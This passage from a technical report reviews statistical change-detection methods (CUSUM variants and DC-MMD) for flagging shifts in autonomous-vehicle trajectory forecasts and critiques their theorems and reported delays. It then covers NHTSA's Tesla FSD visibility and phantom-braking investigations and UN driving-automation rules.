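| Mixture for f, one bell curve for g | 0.95 | 5 | 2.5 s |
| One bell curve for each | 0.54 | 8 | 4 s |

A test that compares each error with a moving average took 15 errors at the same false-alarm rate, and a chi-squared test took 50.

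If f is right, the ratio g/f averages 1 on normal errors even when g is wrong, just like a fair bet on p-values. If the errors are also independent, a threshold of ln γ then guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. A poor g therefore only delays the alarm, but a poor f invalidates the guarantee, so the third version in the table is the riskiest. With two errors a second and one false alarm allowed every ten hours, ln γ is 11.2, and the leading formula gives delays of about 2.8 s for the first version and 5.9 s for the second.

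An engineer who knows nothing about g can assume that a shift adds at least a fixed amount κ to the errors, and use f(x − κ) in place of g(x) in the test. This method, called robust CUSUM, still requires a sensible choice of κ.

The false-alarm figures in the 2024 paper are probably too favourable for real driving. The researchers estimated them by shuffling the recorded errors 10,000 times and measuring how long each shuffled series ran before an alarm. Shuffling removes the correlation between neighbouring errors, which must be strong here because successive forecasts overlap. On ApolloScape, two consecutive six-step forecasts share five of their six future positions. On the road, one badly predicted manoeuvre would produce a run of high errors, which shuffling scatters across the series.

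The false-alarm rate was also high. In one comparison, the natural logarithm of the mean time to false alarm appears to be 4, which is about 55 prediction errors, or one false alarm every 27 s. The logarithm is probably not base 10, because the mean would then be 10,000 errors and each dataset supplied only about 2,200.

### Two error modes

Forecasting errors also rise and fall on familiar roads. *Dynamic Aware* (Guo and Su, 2025) divided normal errors into a low-error mode and a high-error mode. On ApolloScape, 44% of GRIP++'s errors were in the low-error mode, compared with 79% of FQA's. Errors tended to stay in one mode for long stretches on the highways but switched often at city intersections. The number of road users, their speeds and the map did not reliably indicate a switch.

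A CUSUM with one density for all normal driving has to tolerate high errors at any time, even on a quiet stretch of highway. The mode-aware version first estimates the current mode from the latest error x by choosing the mode m with the larger πₘfₘ(x), where πₘ is the share of normal errors in that mode and fₘ is their density. It then adds ln(g(x)/fₘ(x)) to that mode's running sum and raises an alarm when the sum passes the mode's threshold.

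The threshold follows the spread of recent errors. It moves gradually towards

h = (2/d²) ln((1 − β)/α), with d = rσ,

where σ is the standard deviation of recent errors in that mode, r is a tuning factor, and α and β are target rates for false alarms and misses. This rule has an odd property. The running sum has no unit, but σ is a distance, so an engineer who measured the errors in feet instead of metres would get a threshold about 11 times lower. The formula also comes from Wald's test, which makes a single decision. Setting α to 5% therefore doesn't determine how often a CUSUM that runs all day gives a false alarm.

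A later revision of the paper simulated four ways in which the modes might alternate. The delays are in steps.

| How the mode changes in normal driving | Ordinary CUSUM | Mode-aware CUSUM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes during a run | 12.3 | 11.8 | 4% |
| Tends to persist, then switches at random | 18.7 | 11.2 | 40% |
| Switches at arbitrary given times | 17.2 | 12.0 | 30% |
| Random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 7% |

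The paper reports a 14.6% gain for the last row, but the delays it lists work out to 7%. A small gain is unsurprising there, because if the mode carries no information from one step to the next, guessing it helps little, and dividing the evidence between two sums slows both of them. The mode-aware test also had fewer false alarms. In the second row, the mean time to false alarm was 1,200 steps for ordinary CUSUM and about 2,200 for the mode-aware test, which is less than four minutes at ten steps a second.

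The original version requires g. In the revision, Guo and Su also tried the test with only the mean and variance of the shifted errors, and with only an assumed κ. The delay was 8.2 steps with full knowledge, 9.1 with the mean and variance, and 12.4 with the assumed κ, while the false-alarm rate stayed near 0.035. That rate corresponds to a false alarm about every 29 steps, far more often than in the simulations with alternating modes, so the two sets of delays can't be compared directly.

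This family of tests takes little computing time. Making a forecast and running the mode-aware test together took 5.1 ms, compared with 38.7 ms for an ensemble of forecasters.

### How DC-MMD works

DC-MMD replaces g with a measure of how different recent errors are from normal ones. It works in five steps:

1. Before the drive, fit a hidden Markov model to errors from normal driving. Such a model assumes that an unseen state, such as the low-error mode, changes at random with fixed probabilities, and that each state produces errors with its own distribution. The fitted model supplies the reference, which is the distribution of pairs of consecutive errors.
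2. During the drive, pair each error with the one before it. The errors 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 m give the pairs (0.8, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9).
3. Collect the pairs in blocks of m errors. The tests use m = 50.
4. Compute the distance D between the pairs in the block and the reference.
5. Update the running sum W to max(0, W + D − ζ), where ζ is a fixed offset, and raise the alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

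Pairs show the order of the errors. The series 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 contain the same values, so a test that ignored order could not distinguish them. But the pair (1, 1) occurs three times in the first series and never in the second. DC-MMD can therefore detect traffic that has become more erratic even if the errors are no larger on average.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which gives the method the last part of its name. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is 1 when two pairs are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. DC-MMD uses exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²) with s = 0.8. The squared distance between a block and the reference is

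D² = (average k within the block) + (average k within the reference) − 2 × (average k between the two).

Suppose every normal pair is (1, 1) and every pair in the block is (2, 2). The kernel is 1 within each group and 0.21 between them, so D² = 1 + 1 − 0.42 = 1.58 and D is about 1.26. If the block also consisted of (1, 1) pairs, D would be zero. Real errors vary, so even normal blocks have a D slightly above zero, which the offset ζ is meant to cancel.

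### The two theorems

Both of DC-MMD's guarantees come from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, who developed the test to find faults in small electrical grids and solar-power systems. The first limits the worst-case average delay, in Lorden's sense:

delay ≤ mb/(√d − √a)² + m√d/(√d − √a).

Here d is the true distance between shifted and normal pairs, minus ζ. The other quantity, a, limits the average random error in a block's measured distance, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as blocks get longer. The theorem needs d to be larger than a. The second theorem says that

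mean time to false alarm ≥ m exp(qb),

where q is a positive constant that doesn't depend on b. Together, the theorems give the same logarithmic trade-off as CUSUM with known densities, although the constants can be much worse.

They are large for blocks of 50. The formula for a gives at least √(2/49), or 0.20, however weakly the errors are correlated. If a is 0.2 and d is 0.8, the delay limit is 250b + 100 steps. With a threshold b of 1, that is 350 steps, or 35 s at ten steps a second. This is only an upper limit, so the real delay may be far shorter. But the second term is always larger than m, so the theorem can never guarantee a delay below 50 steps. The limit in Zhang and colleagues' original proof includes a further m steps, to allow for the partly filled block in which the shift begins. DC-MMD also uses blocks, but its version of the limit omits these steps.

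A more serious problem is that the offset used in the experiments is too small for the proof of the false-alarm theorem. The proof requires the running sum to drift downwards in normal driving, which Zhang and colleagues ensure by making the offset larger than 2a, or 0.40 with blocks of 50. DC-MMD's fixed reference may remove one of the two sources of random error, but the offset would still have to exceed 0.20, and the experiments use 0.05.

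The offset ζ equals the average distance D of normal blocks, so D − ζ averages zero on normal data and the sum has no tendency to fall. It eventually crosses the threshold by chance. For a sum without drift, the mean time to false alarm grows roughly with the square of the threshold rather than exponentially. A larger offset would restore the guarantee of exponential growth, but the sum would climb more slowly after a shift, and the test might miss small shifts.

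### The reported results

The DC-MMD experiments shifted the observed paths by about 0.5 m on average and at most 1 m, in lanes about 3.5 m wide. This raised the average forecasting error by 148%, from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. At matched false-alarm levels, DC-MMD detected the shifts 15% to 35% sooner than competing methods across the three datasets. The next table gives the detection delays with GRIP++, measured in steps. Its last two columns use distributions that produce very large errors more often than a bell curve does.

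| Detector | Bell-curve errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 17.5 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Mode-aware CUSUM | 26.9 | 32.0 | 34.4 |
| CUSUM with a mixture | 36.2 | 43.4 | 47.0 |
| CUSUM with one bell curve | 41.4 | 57.1 | 62.9 |

DC-MMD has the shortest delay in every column and degrades the least when the errors have heavy tails, probably because its kernel limits how much a single huge error can add to the distance. The same error can make a Gaussian log-likelihood ratio enormous.

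The advantage disappeared in the test for which DC-MMD seems best suited, where the detectors weren't given the distribution of the shifted errors. Robust CUSUM with κ = 2 took 16.4 steps and DC-MMD took 16.7. The paper argues that robust CUSUM matches DC-MMD only when κ suits the shift. This is plausible, but the reported comparison uses only one value of κ. For an engineer who can state the smallest harmful increase in error, robust CUSUM is simpler and needs no blocks.

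Delays from different papers in this series can't be compared. CUSUM with a mixture took 3 steps in the revision of the 2024 paper and 36.2 here. Even the average error of GRIP++ on unaltered NGSIM data differs, at 4.35 m in the 2024 paper, 7.29 m in the revised two-mode paper and 0.73 m in the DC-MMD paper. Alongside the 4.35 m average, the 2024 paper lists a root mean square error of 1.23 m, which is impossible under its own definitions because the root mean square of a set of distances can't be smaller than their average.

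### A delay shorter than half a block

An average delay of 17.5 steps is hard to reconcile with blocks of 50. If the test updates its sum only at the end of each block, it can't raise an alarm until the current block is full. A shift that begins at a random point in a block then goes undetected for about 25 steps on average, even if the first update always triggers the alarm. In the worst case, which is the paper's stated metric, the delay is about 50 steps.

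The experiments may have used a sliding window, with a new distance computed at every step. The paper mentions sliding-window updates when it discusses computing time. A window containing 30 normal errors and 20 shifted ones could well raise an alarm. But Zhang and colleagues' theorems apply to separate blocks. Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 errors, so one chance run of high errors would be counted dozens of times. Zhang and colleagues say that an earlier kernel test with overlapping blocks has an exponential guarantee, but only for sufficiently high thresholds.

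The false-alarm level is just as unclear. The delays in the table are for a mean time to false alarm of "≈ 2", those in the comparison with robust CUSUM are for "≈ 1", and neither value has a unit.

| Possible unit | "≈ 2" in steps | "≈ 1" in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2 | 1 |
| Natural logarithm of steps | 7 | 3 |
| Base-10 logarithm of steps | 100 | 10 |
| Blocks of 50 | 100 | 50 |

Most of these readings are impossible. A detector that gives a false alarm every ten steps on normal data should not need 16.7 steps to raise an alarm after a shift, because false alarms alone would come sooner. Only the last row avoids this contradiction, but a mean of one block would imply that a test with separate blocks raises an alarm at the end of every normal block.

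If "≈ 2" does mean 100 steps, the driver would get a false alarm every 10 s on NGSIM and every 50 s on the other two datasets. The logarithmic trade-off suggests that reducing this to one false alarm in ten hours would make the delay 2.4 to 2.8 times as long, increasing it from 17.5 steps to roughly 49 steps (about 5 s) on NGSIM and 43 steps (about 21 s) on the others.

### Waiting for the outcome

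The reported delays exclude the time the car must wait before it can compute a forecast's error. The papers label each error with the time the car made the forecast, and count the delay in steps of that series. An alarm at the third error after the onset therefore counts as a delay of three steps, although the car cannot compute that error until the forecast period has ended.

The forecasts in the 2024 paper cover 25 steps on NGSIM, 12 on nuScenes and 6 on ApolloScape. NGSIM has ten steps a second, while ApolloScape and the annotated nuScenes data have two. The table adds the wait to the reported delays. This assumes that the DC-MMD tests used the same forecast lengths and that the 17.5 and 26.9 steps apply to each dataset.

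| Dataset | Wait for the outcome | DC-MMD, reported delay | DC-MMD, with the wait | Mode-aware CUSUM, with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 2.5 s | 1.8 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
| nuScenes | 6 s | 8.8 s | 14.8 s | 19.4 s |
| ApolloScape | 3 s | 8.8 s | 11.8 s | 16.4 s |

Many forecasters use only every second frame of NGSIM, which would double the times in the NGSIM row. The wait also reduces DC-MMD's advantage over mode-aware CUSUM, from 35% to 18% on NGSIM.

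The monitor in the braking example had 1.9 s. On all three datasets, the first complete error from a forecast made after the onset arrives later than that, so even the best test on these errors would be too slow.

In real traffic the wait might be somewhat shorter, because when other drivers suddenly behave differently, forecasts made just before the onset also go wrong. A three-second forecast made one second before the onset ends two seconds after it, so on ApolloScape the change would already affect the errors at its last four positions. The experiments exclude this early evidence because they alter only the past path that the forecaster receives, not the actual future path.

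Another remedy would be to score the start of each forecast without waiting for the rest. On ApolloScape, the car can check the first of the six predicted positions after half a second. Early positions are easier to predict, so the errors would be smaller and perhaps harder to tell from normal ones. A monitor could run one CUSUM on the first position and another on the complete forecast, and raise the alarm when either passes its threshold. All three papers use errors over the whole forecast or at its last step, so they don't show how much time this would save.

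### From recordings to a car

The artificial shifts are easier to detect than real ones in some ways and harder in others. Because the search looks for the most damaging change to each path, the errors rise sharply at a known step. Snow or unfamiliar driving habits would probably raise them more slowly and less evenly. But the altered paths stay so close to the originals that a person would hardly notice the difference, and many real shifts are more obvious.

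The recordings also supply more reliable positions than a car has. ApolloScape's positions come from manual annotation, whereas a car must use its own sensors and tracking software to determine where other road users went. If fog makes the tracker lose a vehicle, the monitor cannot measure the error of the forecast for that vehicle. A tracker that is consistently wrong could even make a bad forecast look correct. Guo and Su take the distribution of normal errors from the training data. A network usually makes smaller errors on that data than on new roads of the same kind, so their method could raise false alarms on ordinary trips.

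Another difficulty with nuScenes is that its scenes are short. Each lasts 20 s, or about 40 steps, and a forecast needs 4 past steps and 12 future ones. That leaves about 25 forecasts per scene, so a series of 50 consecutive errors has to join at least two unrelated scenes. A monitor in a car would receive an unbroken series and might behave differently.

No vehicle in these experiments reacts to an alarm, and the DC-MMD paper leaves connecting the alarm to a fallback for future work. With total delays of 4 to 15 s, the alarm would come too late for emergency braking but could still be useful when a car enters a district where people drive differently. The car could then slow down and leave larger gaps. The revision of the 2024 paper proposes an alarm with several thresholds, which would suit this use well. A low threshold could trigger the larger gaps, which do little harm if the alarm is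 false, and a higher one could trigger a request for a person to take over.

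## 2021 to 2026: late warnings and false braking on public roads

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether this warning comes too late or not at all. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars.

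### The visibility investigation

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. By then it had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

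NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes the first stage. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where the alert was also missing or late. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

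The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began work on an updated detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but would not necessarily have prevented them.

Nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because a drive in which the warning came in time usually ends without a crash and so isn't counted. The count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented consistent identification of all such crashes.

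In the document that opened the second stage of its investigation, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated detector and added six recent incidents that may be related. Escalating the investigation could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). But NHTSA has not established that a defect exists.

### The intervals that NHTSA wants to know

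On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In them, NHTSA asks for nearly every term of the time budget, though under other names.

| Interval in the letter | Part of the time budget |
|---|---|
| From the obscurity coming into view to the system detecting it | first part of the detection delay |
| From detection to the alert | rest of the detection delay |
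| From detection to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | time before the system changes its behaviour |
| From the alert to disengagement | time in which the driver can take over while the system still drives |
| From the last visibility alert to the crash | lead time |

The delays in the first two rows have to be added together. If a car detects fog after half a second but waits another three seconds to alert the driver, the warning comes 3.5 s after the onset. NHTSA measures from when the obscurity comes into view, which is the change in the inputs, rather than from the first bad error. For the crashes themselves, it asks only for the lead time, the speed at impact, and any video or logs. Engineers might be able to work out the delay in each crash from those recordings.

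The letter also includes questions about how Tesla built its detectors, such as how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in their training data. This suggests that Tesla trained them to recognise particular conditions, whereas the detectors in the simulated-driving studies were trained only on normal images. A classifier trained on examples of a condition can detect it faster, but has no such advantage on conditions missing from its training data.

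NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car can't clear. This excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights may deal with, but those are the distribution shifts simulator studies use most. Glare is probably harder for a monitor that needs many frames, because it can appear within a fraction of a second when a car turns towards the sun.

NHTSA also wants a list of the changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, with the effect of each on missed detections. The list could show whether Tesla accepted later warnings in exchange for a smoother ride, although the request doesn't imply that it did.

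Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight answers to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes and on false braking. The answer about the detector's general timing was still due on 12 August. By early December, neither a public version of these answers nor a recall decision had appeared.

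The figures may never become public. In the first stage, Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

### Waiting for the driver

An automatic brake can act almost as soon as the alarm sounds, but a driver first has to notice the alert, look at the road, work out what is wrong and move a foot to the pedal. This takeover time adds to the detection delay, and at the speed in the braking example the car travels 26.9 m every second.

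The next table shows how far away a stopped car must be when the shift begins for the driver to stop in time. The assumed detection delay is 1.35 s, which is CUSUM's delay for a shift of one standard deviation with one false alarm in ten hours. The takeover times are also assumed. Deceleration is 8 m/s² on the dry road and 5 m/s² on the wet one.

| Takeover time | Distance needed, dry road | Distance needed, wet road |
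|---|---|---|
| 0 s (automatic braking) | 82 m | 109 m |
| 1 s | 108 m | 136 m |
| 2 s | 135 m | 162 m |
| 3 s | 162 m | 189 m |
| 5 s | 216 m | 243 m |

In the braking example, the stopped car was 97.6 m away, which is enough distance only for automatic braking on a dry road. Full braking has to begin within 1.9 s, so a driver who takes 2 s to react would be too late even if the monitor had no delay.

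The design of the alert affects the takeover time. According to NHTSA's letter, a 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away can hear a chime but may not see a yellow message, so the change may have slowed drivers' responses. NHTSA asks Tesla for its reasons for the change, any tests of the effect on drivers, and data on how quickly drivers respond when they have to intervene.

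Drivers' beliefs about the system also matter. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that FSD was struggling or that they needed to act. In its letter, the agency quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is accurate. A driver who believed the post would have little reason to watch the road more closely in fog.

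Handing control to the driver also helps only if the driver can see better than the cameras. In thick fog the driver may see no better, and the best response is then to slow down, which the car could have started doing itself.

If the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², during the 3 s a driver takes to respond, the distance needed to stop on a dry road falls from 162 m to 135 m. This is the same reduction as if the driver had responded a full second sooner. The car loses 6 m/s, or about 13 mph, during those 3 s. If the alarm was false, the driver experiences this sudden slowdown for no visible reason. A separate NHTSA investigation shows how drivers react to that.

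### What needless braking costs

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. In what drivers call phantom braking, the car slows suddenly on a fast road when nothing is in front of it, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

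These were errors of the cruise control and driver-assistance systems, and NHTSA's account does not show that an out-of-distribution monitor caused them. A network may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. The case is still useful evidence about false alarms, because a needless slowdown affects traffic the same way whatever triggers it.

The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 s. NHTSA counted 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, or nearly four for every 100 cars, and identified no collisions. If each report describes one event and NHTSA would have learned of any collision, the risk of a collision is below about one in 8,600 per event at the 95% confidence level.

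If a car loses 15 mph over 2 s and the driver behind doesn't react, the gap between them shrinks by 6.7 m, about a fifth of a one-second gap at 70 mph, which helps explain the result. The cars also did not come to a stop, and their drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so the low risk may not carry over to it.

The number of incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. But complaints are an uncertain measure. NHTSA observed that they rose around the time of a recall, the opening of its investigation and press reports, and drivers may stop reporting a problem they have got used to. The closing document does not show whether the updates made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles.

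The removal of radar comes up in both investigations. Some of the complaint and field data on unexpected braking coincided with the switch to cameras alone, and in the visibility case NHTSA is asking about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Radar provides a second way to detect whether something is ahead, which could in principle reduce both missed obstacles and false ones. But the timing doesn't prove that removing radar caused either problem.

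If 695,000 cars each used the system for an hour a day, the earlier calculations' rate of one false alarm in ten hours would cause 69,500 needless slowdowns a day. Allowing each car one false alarm a year would reduce this to about 1,900 a day. If frames were independent and the score separated normal from shifted frames well enough to give the 1.35 s detection delay assumed above, this stricter limit would raise the delay only to 1.7 s, which a manufacturer could accept.

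Stopping completely is far more dangerous than slowing down. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles struck them from behind, and both drivers died. A driver-assistance system was engaged in each car, but Tesla redacted the accounts of what happened, so the reason for the stops is unknown. The stops may have had nothing to do with an alarm, but they show that stopping in a freeway lane can't count as a safe state.

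### UN rules for cars

Aviation rules allow a fixed number of seconds for a warning about a bad satellite signal. The UN rules for cars depend on who is responsible for the driving.

Under United Nations Regulation 171, the driver stays responsible throughout when a system only assists with driving, so the time the driver needs to take over remains part of the time budget. The Netherlands approved the supervised version of FSD under this rule in April 2026.

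*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive the car on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. It lists bad weather among the events that may require the system to hand control back to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must also monitor its sensors' range and any failures "on a continuous basis".

The regulation's definition of the continuous check sets no time limit for detecting that the weather has become too bad. A monitor can examine every frame and still need seconds of evidence before it raises an alarm, so checking continuously does not by itself limit the delay.

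The regulation does set a threshold for a collision that is already close. The risk is "imminent" when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid the collision, and the system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. For a car approaching a stopped car at 26.9 m/s, the risk becomes imminent at a distance of 72 m, 0.9 s into the braking example. But the system can recognise this only if it detects the stopped car, and in the crashes that Tesla's answers revealed, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

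In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared way of checking them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These vehicles have no driver to take over, so their time budget doesn't include human takeover time, but they must always have a safe action they can take on their own.

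Regulation 157 also ties the system's maximum speed to what its sensors can do in the current conditions, which could make a late alarm less dangerous. Suppose a car needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If it can reliably recognise obstacles 60 m away, it can drive at up to about 80 km/h and still stop in time. If fog cuts this range to 30 m, the limit falls to 54 km/h.

A car that keeps adjusting its speed in this way doesn't depend on a single well-timed alarm, and an occasional wrong estimate slows it slightly instead of triggering an emergency stop. But it needs a reliable estimate of visibility. If glare blinds the camera and the estimate stays at 60 m, the car will keep driving at 80 km/h.
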